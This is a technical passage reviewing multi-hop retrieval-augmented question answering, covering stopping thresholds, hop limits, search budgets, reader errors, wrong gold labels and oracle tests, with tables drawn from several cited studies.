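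5. Choose the threshold from the lower end of the confidence interval for precision, not from the observed value. To be 95% sure that at least 90% of stops are right, a team needs 29 stops with no errors, 46 with one error or 61 with two. At Luo's rate of 69 early stops in 800 questions, getting 61 would take about 700 validation questions.
6. Fix the threshold and run it once on the test questions, comparing each question's result with the result from the system's usual rule.

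Saved trajectories are enough to test rules that only decide when to stop. In a system such as S2G-RAG, the judge also writes the next query, so changing the judge changes the later evidence, and the team has to run the searches again.

For the final comparison, Luo's study and Roh and Han's both allowed a loss of at most two points of accuracy and required the whole 95% interval to stay within that limit. This is stricter than checking the average loss. On HotpotQA with gold claims, Roh and Han's rule lost only 0.9 points on average, but it failed because the interval ran from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 0.8. However, a rule that almost never stops early will pass easily, since it changes few answers. The team should therefore also limit the share of early stops that are wrong. Luo's judge would have failed any such limit below 39%.

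The team should split the results by number of hops, because the longest chains give a judge the most chances to stop too early, and an average dominated by two-hop questions can hide these early stops. The team should also repeat the test on the collection the system will actually search. When Roh and Han moved from the ten or so paragraphs supplied with each HotpotQA question to the whole of Wikipedia, their rule ended the search on only 6.4% of questions, down from 67.6%. Exact match was 39.1% on that 6.4%, compared with 10.9% over all questions. The rule was now good at picking out answers worth trusting, but it saved only 4% of the searches.

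## Setting limits on hops and search rounds

Most systems limit the number of hops, search rounds or both, so that a search ends even if the system never judges its evidence sufficient. Fu and colleagues attributed 16% of their sampled failures to chains longer than their hop limit of four, and this was the only class of failure they marked as not fixable.

### Why systems cap chain length

The number of paths multiplies with every hop. If each entity has 20 neighbors, a seed entity has 400 two-step paths, 8,000 three-step paths, 160,000 four-step paths and 3.2 million five-step paths. *Paths-over-Graph* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports the size of the part of Freebase that its system collects around the entities named in a question. This part averaged 3.5 million entities for CWQ questions and about 244,000 for WebQSP questions. Pruning the parts that did not help connect the named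 entities still left an average of 1.6 million for CWQ.

S-Path-RAG typically keeps 50 to 200 candidate paths. In the example with 20 neighbors, 200 candidates are one in 800 of the four-step paths and one in 16,000 of the five-step paths. A scorer chooses the candidates, so the right path can still be among them. Suppose there is one right path and each wrong path has the same small chance of outranking it. To keep the expected number of wrong paths ahead of it below 200, that chance must be below 0.125% at four steps and 0.00625% at five. Each extra hop lowers this limit by a factor of 20, and scorers tend to get worse as chains get longer.

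A system can avoid listing every path by pruning after each hop. If it keeps the best 200 partial paths each time, it scores only 4,000 extensions at the next hop, however long the chain. But it loses the right path if that path falls outside the top 200 after any hop.

### Can a chain exceed a limit of four?

The hop limit is a setting, and S-Path-RAG's published algorithm, for example, takes it as an input along with the number of candidates, so a developer could raise it from four to five. The obstacles are the extra computation a larger search needs and the difficulty of ranking its results, and both can be reduced.

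Fu and colleagues tested a larger number of candidates, but not a higher hop limit:

| Candidate paths | F1 | Latency |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 77.4 | 2.9 |
| 200 | 78.2 | 3.8 |
| 400 | 78.3 | 5.7 |

Going from 50 to 400 candidates nearly doubled the latency and added 0.9 points of F1, with almost all of the F1 gain reached by 200 candidates. The paper gives these latencies in milliseconds, but its efficiency comparison lists 3.8 seconds for the same system. The table is labeled CWQ, but its score of 78.2 matches the system's main result on WebQSP, not its 75.2 on CWQ. If the test used WebQSP, it included no chains longer than two hops, so it provides no evidence about longer ones.

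The 16% class is hard to reconcile with the datasets. Fu and colleagues themselves say that WebQSP questions need at most two hops and CWQ questions at most four, so none of these 32 failures should exceed the limit. *Enrich-on-Graph* (2025) gives the same maximums and reports that 20.75% of CWQ questions need three or more hops.

One possible explanation is how Freebase stores facts. A triple can connect only two things, so a fact involving three or more gets an intermediate node. *TimeMachine* (2015) gives the example of an actor's role in a film. One edge leads from the actor to a node for the performance, and others lead from that node to the film (*The Avengers*) and the character (Iron Man). The path from the actor to the film therefore has two edges, although a person would call it one fact. *HopRefusalBench* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, defines a hop as one real-world relation,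 so it would count this path as a single hop. If CWQ's four hops were facts in this sense, some of its chains could have up to eight edges.

But the hop counts for WebQSP already include the intermediate nodes. According to *SQALER* (2021), the answer paths of WebQSP's two-hop questions always pass through one, so these questions are two-hop only because each edge counts as a hop. *Enrich-on-Graph* lists CWQ in the same table as WebQSP, and unless the hops were counted differently for the two datasets, CWQ's maximum of four is also a number of edges. In that case, intermediate nodes would not explain the 16%.

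Four other explanations are possible, and Fu and colleagues don't give enough detail to choose among them:

- **The annotators counted relations in the gold query.** Tan and colleagues did this for a sample of CWQ and WebQSP questions and found some with eight or more. A query also contains conditions, such as a date or a second named entity, so it can have many more relations than its longest chain has hops.
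- **The search began at the wrong entity.** The answer may be four hops from the right seed and six from the wrong one. This would be a linking error.
- **A triple was missing from the graph.** Only a longer detour would then lead to the answer, and adding the triple would fix it.
- **The limit was three in some runs.** At the lower of S-Path-RAG's two usual limits, four-hop questions would be out of reach, and raising the limit to four would fix them.

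None of these shows that the failures are unfixable, but the possible gain is small. If the 16% share of errors holds for CWQ, where 22.1% of answers were wrong, fixing all of these failures would correct at most 3.5% of answers.

### Results on four to eight hops

Fu and colleagues also tested S-Path-RAG on EcoRAG, a benchmark of economics questions that need four to eight hops. The questions are grouped by whether their evidence chains converge on one entity, diverge from one, or run in a single line. The table compares S-Path-RAG with the best of seven other systems in each row. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result, so it is 1 if that result always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Hit@10 is the share of questions with a relevant result in the top ten.

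| Shape | Hops | Questions | MRR, best other | MRR, S-Path-RAG | Hit@10, best other | Hit@10, S-Path-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converging | 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 100% | 100% |
| Converging | 5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 100% | 100% |
| Converging | 6 | 23 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 100% | 100% |
| Converging | 7 | 47 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 89% | 92% |
| Converging | 8 | 17 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 76% | 70% |
| Diverging | 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 100% | 100% |
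| Diverging | 5 | 10 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 90% | 95% |
| Diverging | 6 | 70 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 81% | 89% |
| Diverging | 7 | 8 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 100% | 100% |
| Diverging | 8 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 100% | 100% |
| Linear | 4 | 4 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 100% | 100% |
| Linear | 5 | 6 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 83% | 90% |
| Linear | 6 | 77 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 84% | 86% |

Eight of the 13 rows have ten questions or fewer, and three have only one. In the four six- and seven-hop rows with at least 23 questions, S-Path-RAG's MRR is 0.07 to 0.08 higher than the best other system's. This is moderate evidence that it does better at those lengths, although the paper gives no confidence intervals.

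Fu and colleagues write that S-Path-RAG consistently outperforms the other systems, but another system has a higher MRR in four rows of the results table, including both rows for eight hops. On the 17 converging eight-hop questions, plain text retrieval with the question split into sub-questions did best. It returned a relevant result in the top ten for 13 of them, compared with about 12 for S-Path-RAG. On the single diverging eight-hop question, plain retrieval without splitting ranked a relevant result first.

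Some of S-Path-RAG's figures can't come from a single run. With one question, MRR has to be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which rules out 0.28 and 0.60. With ten questions, a Hit@10 of 95% is impossible. Averages over several runs could produce these numbers, but Fu and colleagues don't mention repeated runs for this test.

The researchers also don't explain how a system with a hop limit of four handles eight-hop questions. The test's unbranched questions have at most six hops and the longer ones have branches, so the system may combine several shorter paths. Later search rounds may also start from entities found in earlier ones. Or the researchers may have raised the limit for this test, in which case raising it could also fix the failures they call unfixable.

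On converging questions, S-Path-RAG's mean average precision was 0.40 at six hops, 0.32 at seven and 0.13 at eight. This metric rewards a system for ranking all the relevant items near the top, not just one. Even when the system finds part of an eight-hop chain, it usually ranks much of the rest low.

### Ways around the limit

**Splitting the question.** A system that answers one sub-question at a time can apply its hop limit to each sub-question. With 20 neighbors per entity, an eight-hop chain is one of 25.6 billion paths, but four two-hop searches cover only 1,600. However, every intermediate answer has to be right. On EcoRAG, splitting the question raised plain retrieval's Hit@10 from 36 to 42 of the 47 converging seven-hop questions, and from 10 to 13 of the 17 eight-hop ones. On the 77 linear six-hop questions, Hit@10 fell from 61 to 57. Splitting may therefore help more when the evidence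 has branches that a system can search separately.

**Searching from both ends.** If the question names two entities, a system can search outward from each until the paths meet. When each entity has 20 neighbors, finding a six-step path this way means exploring three steps from each end, or 16,000 paths instead of 64 million. Tan and colleagues' system does this with a depth limit of three for each named entity, so a path through two named entities can have up to six triples. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it correctly answered 80.2% of CWQ questions with several named entities and 70.3% of those with one. The second name is also a useful clue, so the search method may not account for the whole difference.

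The method does not directly help with a question such as the Metallica one, which names only the song. When the first search isn't enough, Tan and colleagues' system has a language model predict an answer, then looks for paths that include it. With millions of entities within reach, there may well be a path to a wrong prediction too, and it would look like evidence. They also tested depth limits from one to four on 500 questions from each of CWQ and WebQSP. Accuracy rose with depth but improved little beyond a limit of three, and they attribute hallucinations to very deep searches.

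HippoRAG 2 has no hop limit. It uses Personalized PageRank, which scores each node by how often a random walker would visit it. The walker starts at entities matched to the question, follows edges at random, and regularly jumps back to the start. Every node connected to the starting entities gets some score, but the score shrinks with distance. If each entity has 20 neighbors, each hop along a single route divides the score by at least 20. Nodes that many short routes lead to therefore score higher, and a distant node at the end of one long chain scores very low.

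Syahfaril and colleagues compared HippoRAG 2 with SHREK, which searches only the neighborhood of its seed entities. Averaged over seven datasets, F1 was 49.3 for HippoRAG 2 and 48.2 for SHREK. On 2WikiMultihopQA, 15.7% of questions were answered correctly only by HippoRAG 2 and 4.6% only by SHREK. On MuSiQue, the figures were 12.6% and 9.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

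The researchers attribute the 2WikiMultihopQA gap to entities that the local search never reached. But they list those questions as two-hop, and SHREK can already expand up to three steps from its seeds, so a higher hop limit may not close the gap. HippoRAG 2 also differs in other ways, including its fallback to dense retrieval, so the walk may not explain the whole gap. Extending SHREK's chains further did not raise its F1 on MuSiQue validation questions, which was 0.513 at a depth of two, 0.483 at three and 0.510 at four. The researchers think the extra passages were off topic and displaced better ones. They did not time the two systems, so it is unknown whether the local search is faster.

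### Measured results at five hops

Qiu and colleagues built a test with longer chains, HotpotQA-Long, by following links between Wikipedia pages. It has 100 questions each for three, four and five hops, and systems search a collection of about 555,000 passages. Each question names only the starting entity. The table shows the share of questions for which a system had every gold passage in its top ten.

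| System | Longest search allowed | 3 hops | 4 hops | 5 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues' retriever | Eight steps | 56.8% | 24.6% | 7.4% |
| Search-R1 | Four searches | 49% | 23% | 5% |
| MDR, an earlier step-by-step retriever | Two hops | 35% | 8% | 1% |
| HippoRAG 2 | No hop limit | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| One dense search | One search | 3% | 0% | 0% |

HippoRAG 2 did poorly on long chains even though the researchers gave it a smaller, easier collection. The test is hard for methods that search only once, because its makers removed questions whose last passage a keyword search could find directly. Still, removing the hop limit did not make long chains reachable.

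Even with a limit of eight steps, more than enough for five hops, the best retriever found the full chain for only 7.4% of five-hop questions. If every hop in a question is equally likely to succeed, its results imply a success rate per hop of 83% on three-hop questions, 70% on four-hop and 59% on five-hop. So multiplying errors don't fully explain why longer chains fail more often. Other reasons include that the retriever trained on questions of at most four hops and that a longer chain leaves fewer spare steps for correcting mistakes.

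MDR probably missed many of the longer chains because of its two-hop limit, but it also uses a different model and training data. On a similar test built from Wikidata, no system completed more than one in ten of the four-hop and five-hop chains, though the test had only 45 four-hop and 12 five-hop questions.

### When the search budget runs out

An agent limited to four searches can follow a five-hop chain only if one search returns two of the needed passages, whereas 15 searches are enough if the agent wastes few of them. Search-R1's four-search limit may therefore be part of the reason it scores 5% on five-hop questions.

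The limit on search rounds should allow for retries. Suppose each search has a 50% chance of completing the next hop, independently of earlier attempts, and the agent can always tell whether it succeeded. The agent would complete a five-hop chain within eight searches 36% of the time, and within 15 searches 94% of the time. Real agents do worse, since they often mistake a wrong intermediate answer for a right one.

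When a system reaches its limit, it can guess, decline to answer, or report what it has found and what is missing. S-Path-RAG returns its latest answer, even though its confidence never reached the threshold. Tan and colleagues' system combines the paths it has found with the model's own knowledge. Wei and colleagues have their agent return a partial answer that names the unsupported sub-questions. They don't report how many questions reached the limit, and they don't compare partial answers with guessing or declining.

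The choice can change a system's score without changing its search. In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 questions finish within the budget, with 75% of answers correct, and a guess on the other 200 would be right 25% of the time. Substring match counts an answer as correct if it contains the gold answer.

| Response when the budget runs out | Exact match | Substring match | Correct among full answers |
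|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Partial answer that includes the guess | 60% | 65% | 75% |
| Decline | 60% | 60% | 75% |

Guessing gives the highest exact match because most benchmarks score both a wrong answer and no answer as zero. For users, a wrong answer is often worse than no answer. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right one does good, guessing is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds c ÷ (1 + c). This threshold is 50% when c is 1 and 75% when c is 3.

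A system that declines to answer too readily can also lose correct answers. *Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* (2025) tested five model configurations on 50 three-hop and 50 six-hop questions. Adding retrieval raised accuracy by about 9.5 points on average, but the Kimi and Wenxin models gained less. When their searches returned irrelevant text, they sometimes declined to answer questions they had answered correctly without searching.

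A partial answer is the most useful of the three when the missing hop is clear. For the Metallica question, a system could reply that the band is Metallica and that it found no evidence about the orchestra. The user can then finish the search, but the reply scores zero on exact match. Developers should therefore report how often the system reached each limit, and report accuracy on those questions separately. Otherwise a change in how the system responds at the limit can look like a change in how well it searches.

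## Checking whether the evidence was found and not used

A reader model can receive the passages about *Seek and Destroy* and Metallica and still answer "Melbourne Symphony Orchestra" because it also received a passage about Kiss. Better entity linking or a longer search would not correct that answer, because the search had already found the necessary evidence. Before repairing the search, a team needs to know how many wrong answers the reader gave despite having complete evidence.

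The share of wrong answers given with complete evidence limits how much better searching can help. If a system gets 40% of questions wrong and had complete evidence for half of those, a perfect search can raise its accuracy by at most 20 percentage points.

| Fault | What the reader received | What could repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing passage | Not the passage it needed | Better linking, queries or ranking, or a later stop |
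| Missing fact | The right passage, which does not state the fact | A different passage, or a corrected label |
| Reader error | The fact, clearly stated | A better model or prompt, or fewer distractors |

### Missing passages and missing facts

Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026) measured the first two faults in this table hop by hop in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*. Their system uses GPT-4.1-mini to write one sub-question at a time and fetches three passages for each with a keyword search. They ran it on 2,417 MuSiQue questions, which contain 6,404 hops. For each hop, the same model read the sub-question and the passages retrieved so far, without the expected answer, and judged whether the passages were enough to answer the sub-question.

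| Hop | Hops judged | Evidence sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,417 | 68.5% |
| 2 | 2,417 | 43.7% |
| 3 | 1,165 | 30.7% |
| 4 | 405 | 18.5% |

Mo and colleagues then checked whether the system had retrieved each hop's gold passage. Of the 6,401 hops with a labeled gold passage, 30.7% were missing the passage. In another 27.3%, the system had the passage but the judge did not find the needed fact. In the remaining 42.0%, the system had the passage and the judge found the fact. They call the second group "extraction failures" and conclude that even a perfect retriever would leave 47% of the deficient hops (those in the first two groups) unrepaired.

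To test this, they searched again at hops where a small classifier predicted that the fact was missing. Adding three passages found with a reworded sub-question raised accuracy by 8.6 points where the gold passage had been missing. Fetching 20 candidates and keeping the three that a cross-encoder ranked highest raised it by 25.3 points. Where the system already had the gold passage but not the fact, accuracy fell by 0.5 points.

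On three-hop questions, searching again to add passages at every hop lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, while doing so only at the flagged hops raised it by 2.1 points.

The paper defines extraction failure in two ways. In the abstract, it means the system could not extract the fact from the passage, which is the reader's mistake. In the main analysis, it means the passage does not contain the fact, which is a gap in the collection or a bad label. The judge tests only whether the passages contain the fact. If the reader has the fact and ignores it, the hop counts among the 42.0% with no fault, so the study does not measure reader errors.

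### Why 9% per hop and 27.3% overall do not fit

Mo and colleagues give two figures for extraction failures, 27.3% overall and around 9% at every hop depth, because they count a gold passage as retrieved in two different ways. For the 27.3%, they count it if it is anywhere in the accumulated passages. In an appendix, they count it only if the hop's own search found it, which gives 598 extraction failures, or 9.3% of hops.

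Subtracting one count from the other gives the following breakdown, assuming that the accumulated passages include everything the hop's own search found.

| Gold passage | Hops | Judged to have enough evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the hop's own search | 3,275 | 2,677 (82%) |
| Found only by another search | 1,164 | 13 (1%) |
| Not found | 1,962 | About 455 (23%) |

The middle row is implausible because a system that has found the gold passage should not do worse than one that never found it. Perhaps the judge did not receive those passages, or the search found them only after the judge had assessed the hop. Either way, those 1,151 failures are not good evidence that the passages lack the facts they are supposed to contain.

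That leaves 598 hops, or about 18% of the roughly 3,260 hops without enough evidence. The other 82% lacked a gold passage when it was needed, so better retrieval could help much more than Mo and colleagues suggest.

Even the count of 598 may be too high. When people checked 200 of the judge's verdicts, they disagreed with 16, and in 12 of those the judge had been too strict. Each single-hop question in MuSiQue also comes with a passage that should answer it, so if the passage does lack the fact, the label is wrong.

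The rates also vary by dataset. Extraction failures made up 3.1% of hops on HotpotQA. On 2WikiMultihopQA, they made up 2.7% of hops for comparison questions and 16.6% for multi-step questions. Switching from keyword search to an embedding-based retriever did not reduce extraction failures on MuSiQue or HotpotQA.

### Wrong answers with complete evidence

Some of Mo and colleagues' results point to reader errors. Their classifier flagged no hops in 556 of the MuSiQue questions, but the system still got 31% of those questions wrong. The classifier agrees with the judge on only 79% of hops, so it probably missed some gaps.

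Two other studies count reader errors directly. Nahid and Rafiei do so for PRISM, which chooses among passages that each benchmark supplies. *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (Zarrinkia, 2026) does so for KET-RAG, which extracts a graph from documents and gives the reader about 10,000 tokens of entity descriptions, relations, summaries and source text. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each study attributes to the reader.

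| System and reader | What counts as having the evidence | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, GPT-4o | All gold evidence retrieved | 37% | 33% | 54% |
| KET-RAG, Llama 8B | Gold answer appears in the text | 84% | 80% | 73% |
| KET-RAG, Llama 70B with a structured prompt | Gold answer appears in the text | 74% | 69% | 64% |

Much of the difference comes from how complete evidence is defined. KET-RAG's text can contain the words "San Francisco Symphony" in a passage that never mentions Metallica, and Zarrinkia would still count the evidence as found. Mo and colleagues measured how much this kind of matching overstates the evidence found. The expected answer appeared in the retrieved text for 59.8% of MuSiQue hops, but their judge found enough evidence for only 49.1%.

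Comparison questions make the problem worse because they often name the answer. Any text about the two basketball players in HotpotQA's Jordan and Bryant question contains the right name, even if it doesn't say how many teams each one played for.

Zarrinkia's own results suggest that the test is not very informative on 2WikiMultihopQA. The 8-billion-parameter model answered 32% of questions correctly when the answer appeared in the text and 28% when it did not. The answer was in the text for 80% of the questions the model got wrong, almost the same as the 81% for all questions.

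The same model replied "I don't know" to 52% of MuSiQue questions. Zarrinkia also counts these refusals as reasoning failures whenever the answer's name appears somewhere in the text, even if the bridge passage was missing and refusing was the right response.

Nahid and Rafiei's test is stricter, but they define its percentages in two ways. In the text, 37% is the share of wrong HotpotQA answers that came with complete evidence, while in the table's caption it is the share of questions with complete evidence that PRISM got wrong. The counts fit the text, since 85 of 229 wrong answers is 37%. On MuSiQue, 97 of 181 wrong answers came with complete evidence. With an exact match of 31%, 181 wrong answers imply a test of about 260 questions, although the paper describes samples of 500.

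The share of wrong HotpotQA answers that came with all the evidence also depends on whether evidence is counted in sentences or passages. PRISM found 90.9% of the gold passages, and each question has two, so at most 18.2% of the 500 questions (91) can have lacked one. At least 138 of the 229 wrong answers, or 60%, therefore came with both gold passages. The reported 37% must be the share for which PRISM had kept every gold sentence.

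Exact match inflates these shares, and a system can sometimes answer correctly without all the gold evidence. PRISM correctly answered 43% of the HotpotQA questions for which it lacked some gold evidence, and 64% of such questions in MultiHopRAG, a set of questions about news articles.

The share of errors attributed to the reader also depends on how hard the search is. If the search were perfect, every error would be a reader error, even with an excellent reader. PRISM searches 20 passages per MuSiQue question and attributes 54% of wrong answers to the reader. Wei and colleagues' agent, which has to search a much larger collection, had reasoning errors in only 9% of its wrong MuSiQue answers before they added the checklist. A high share may mean a weak reader or a strong search. A team should therefore also report accuracy on questions with complete evidence.

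Gao and colleagues found that their knowledge-graph system had retrieved a matching path in about half of its remaining CWQ failures. Their main results imply a lower limit for this share. The system's paths included the annotated one for 76.2% of CWQ questions, so a missing path can explain at most 23.8 percentage points of its 34.7% error rate. The system therefore had the annotated path in at least 31% of its failures. On WebQSP, the same calculation gives at least 19%.

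### Better answers from the same evidence

Changing the prompt while keeping the retrieved text fixed gives more direct evidence of reader errors. Zarrinkia asked the models to break each question into triple patterns like those in SPARQL, a query language for graphs, before answering. For the running example, the patterns would be roughly (Seek and Destroy, composed by, ?band) and (?band, collaborated with, ?symphony). The models then fill in each unknown from the retrieved text.

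| Accuracy on the same retrieved text | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, direct answer | 67.0% | 31.4% | 23.6% |
| Llama 8B, triple patterns | 70.6% | 45.6% | 28.8% |
| Llama 70B, direct answer | 78.0% | 48.8% | 35.2% |
| Llama 70B, triple patterns | 80.2% | 61.0% | 43.8% |

An ordinary step-by-step prompt did even better for the smaller model on 2WikiMultihopQA, raising accuracy to 52.6% and correcting at least 31% of its wrong answers without retrieving anything new. Some of the gain came from the model refusing to answer less often, on 25% of questions instead of 46%.

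Cutting the text from about 10,000 to 4,000 tokens, by keeping only the parts near the question's entities in the graph, had mixed effects. On average, it raised the 8B model's accuracy by 6.0 points with triple patterns but lowered it by 2.9 points without them. On text from LightRAG, another graph-based system, it lowered accuracy in most of the tests.

Removing distractors can also correct answers that already had complete evidence. Nahid and Rafiei gave GPT-4o three versions of the evidence.

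| Exact match | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All supplied passages | 44.2 | 43.2 | 19.8 |
| Passages chosen by PRISM | 54.2 | 48.6 | 31.2 |
| Gold evidence only | 64.8 | 61.4 | 38.8 |

The full set of passages always includes the gold ones, so every error in the first row would count as a reader error under the definitions above. Yet showing the reader only the gold evidence added 18 to 21 points. The ceiling therefore holds for repairs that only add evidence, such as better linking or stopping later. A better scorer can exceed it because it also removes text that misleads the reader.

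### Step-by-step search against gold passages

The score with gold evidence is not always an upper limit on what search can achieve. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) reports that all eleven models tested did better when they searched for the evidence themselves than when they were given the gold evidence.

The study used 1,186 chemistry questions of one to four hops with short answers. Each model answered from memory, then with all the gold passages at once, then with a search tool. In the search condition, the model wrote a partial answer after each search and either wrote a new query or finished, with a limit of five searches. It saw the ten newest passages in full and up to two from each earlier search. Another language model graded the answers, accepting synonyms and chemical formulas.

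The models' average accuracy was 37.2% when they answered from memory, 69.1% when they were given the gold passages and 80.9% when they searched. Searching improved on the gold passages by 2.7 points for Mistral Large and by as much as 25.6 points for GPT-4o. Too much text is unlikely to explain the gap, since the gold passages for a four-hop question total only about 750 tokens.

Much of the gain came from writing out the reasoning. GPT-4o had answered in about ten tokens when given the gold passages, but wrote about 450 when it searched. Astaraki and colleagues therefore retested three models with the gold passages and a prompt to reason step by step.

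| Accuracy | Gold passages | Gold passages, step-by-step prompt | Own searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 78.1% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.1% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 73.3% | 83.2% | 86.1% |

For GPT-4o, the prompt closed 21.8 points of the 25.6-point gap. The 3 to 4 points left for each model may come from receiving evidence in stages, as Astaraki and colleagues argue. But searching models could also find passages outside the gold set that state a fact more clearly, and the test does not separate these two explanations.

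Testing with gold evidence measures how well one reader model answers with one prompt and one set of labeled passages. If the prompt allows only a short answer, the score understates what better retrieval could achieve, and a team could wrongly conclude that its retrieval is already good enough.

After searching, the models also got wrong an average of 6.7% of the questions they had answered correctly from memory, ranging from 2.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 14.1% for Mistral Large. With gold passages, the number of questions that all eleven models failed did not rise steadily with the number of hops: 8 one-hop, 21 two-hop, 15 three-hop and 29 four-hop. These are counts, not rates, so they don't show that two-hop questions were harder than three-hop ones.

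### How the chemistry searches failed

Astaraki and colleagues had a language model compare each run's log with the gold chain and label the faults. The accuracy figures in the table cover only questions that a model could not answer from memory.

| Fault | Average rate | Range across models | Accuracy with the fault | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed at least one hop | 16% of questions | 9–29% | 49.2% | 77.9% |
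| Fixed on a distractor | 20% of runs | 15–26% | 30.9% | 84.8% |
| Stopped too early | 18% of runs | 3–35% | 61.5% | 74.2% |
| Failed to compose the answer | 87% of wrong answers | 72–96% | – | – |

The faults overlap, so the rates cannot be added. The rates also come from different samples. For example, GPT-5's distractor rate is 11.1% in the main text and 17.2% in the appendix. The table uses the appendix figure.

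A hop counts as covered if any retrieved text mentions its main entity or relation, which is a lenient test. Astaraki and colleagues write that the final hop was often missed but give no separate rate for it. GPT-5 missed hops most often and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often.

**Fixation on a distractor.** In these runs, the search settled on a similar but wrong group of chemicals. One question describes the phosphines and asks which class of ligands works alongside them. The first search returned a sentence naming both the phosphines and the right answer, N-heterocyclic carbenes. Later searches returned more and more text about phosphines, and the model answered "phosphine ligands". The 54-point accuracy gap exaggerates the harm from fixation, because hard questions are more likely to cause both fixation and wrong answers.

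In 87% of wrong answers, composition failed: the retrieved text contained the right answer, but the model named something else, stayed vague or merged two entities. Counting only runs that covered every hop, the figure falls to 59% of wrong answers. Even that may overstate how often the model failed to use evidence it had, because text counts as retrieved if any search returned it. The model saw only two passages from each earlier search, so the right one may have been dropped before it answered.

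**Badly timed stops.** An early stop means finishing in fewer searches than the question has hops, with weak evidence. Accuracy was only slightly lower when searching continued after enough evidence was found (73.2%) than when it stopped at the right time (74.2%). GPT-5 often didn't check what it already knew. On 124 of the 390 multi-hop questions it could answer from memory, it stopped after the compulsory first search, without evidence for every hop.

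The 35% early-stopping rate for GPT-4o, the highest in the appendix, is probably an error. Elsewhere, Astaraki and colleagues describe GPT-4o as tending to search too long. They also estimate that stopping early lowers its accuracy by 13.7 points when it happens and by 0.9 points overall, which implies a rate of about 7%.

The most common fault varies by model. GPT-5 had the highest rate of missed hops and the lowest rate of failed composition, while Mistral Large rarely lacked the answer but often misused it. A team that changes its language model may therefore need to recheck what causes its failures. All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not hold for current models.

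### Facts missing from the graph

Some failures come from gaps in the knowledge graph, not from the system that searches it. If the graph lacks the triple linking Metallica to its orchestra, no search can follow that hop, and the log will appear to show a retrieval failure. The path may also end at an entity that has no name in the graph, so the reader gets an identifier code instead of an answer.

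Gao and colleagues' comparison of six systems gives some indirect evidence on CWQ. The systems retrieved very different amounts of text, and on average between 2% and 25% of the entities they returned were gold answers. But they all found a similar share of the gold answers, from 71.1% to 75.6%. If better searching were enough, the systems that retrieved the most text should have found many more. Researchers usually run these systems on the same prepared pieces of Freebase, so one explanation is that some answers are missing from those pieces or are too far from the starting entity.

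By contrast, Fu and colleagues report retrieving a gold path for 95.7% of CWQ questions. They may have used a different part of the graph or a looser definition of a gold path.

WebQSP and CWQ include a formal query for each question, written for the full Freebase graph. A team can run that query on the part of the graph its system searches to check whether the answer is reachable. If the query returns nothing, the failure comes from the graph, and the team should exclude that question when estimating how much a better linker, scorer or stopping rule could help.

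### Wrong gold answers

If the gold answer is wrong or too narrow, a correct response is scored as a failure, which often looks like a reader error. For example, WebQSP lists only Zeus as a sibling of Demeter, so "Hera" gets no credit.

One of Astaraki and colleagues' examples of failed composition is similar. The question asks in what field researchers would study a reaction involving a uranium compound. The gold answer is "uranium chemistry", and the model answered "actinide chemistry". Uranium is an actinide, so the model's answer is broader but not false, and a chemist might well accept both. Astaraki and colleagues count it as a reasoning failure because the retrieved text contained the exact phrase "uranium chemistry".

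Wrong gold answers account for a larger share of failures as systems improve. Suppose 5% of the gold answers in a dataset are wrong and a system loses credit on all of them. Gao and colleagues' system gets 34.7% of CWQ questions wrong by Hits@1, so wrong gold answers would account for 14% of its failures there. On WebQSP, where it gets 14.0% wrong, they would account for 36%. A developer who mistook those failures for reader errors could waste months trying to fix them.

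Questions that every model misses are a good place to look for bad labels. In the chemistry test, all eleven models failed on 73 questions with the gold passages and on 21 with their own searches. Someone who knows the subject could check a list that short in a day or two. The reviewer should see the question, the source passages and both answers, without knowing which is the gold one.

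## Testing whether a repair works

Labeling a failure as a linking error implies that the system would have answered correctly with the right entity. A team can check this before building anything by supplying the right entity and running the question again. If the answer is still wrong, a better linker would not have helped.

### Oracle tests

An oracle test replaces one component's output with the correct output and lets the rest of the system run as usual. In the running example, a linking oracle supplies Metallica's song. The system still has to find the band and the orchestra, rank the passages, stop at the right time and write the answer. The rise in accuracy over all test questions is roughly the most that improving that component alone could add.

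Several studies have run tests of this kind:

| Component | What the test supplied | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Following links from pages already found (*DetouR*) | The best choice among the top five links | At most 3.1 points of exact match |
| Stopping (Luo) | The best round for each question | 4.5 points of exact match over four fixed searches |
| Choosing passages (Nahid and Rafiei) | Only the gold evidence | 7.6 to 12.8 points of exact match |
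| Ranking paths (Jo and Choi) | The gold path | 15.4 points of accuracy over their best method |

The gains come from different systems and datasets, so they don't show that ranking generally matters more than stopping. Each team has to run the tests on its own system. An oracle can also understate the possible gain. Astaraki and colleagues found that models given the gold passages but required to answer briefly did worse than models that searched for themselves.

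Testing one component at a time can miss the benefit of fixing two together. Suppose that of 100 failures, 30 have only a linking fault, 20 have only a stopping fault, 20 have both and 30 have neither. The linking oracle alone corrects 30 and the stopping oracle alone corrects 20, but together they correct 70. A team should therefore also test the oracles cumulatively, adding them in the order the components run.

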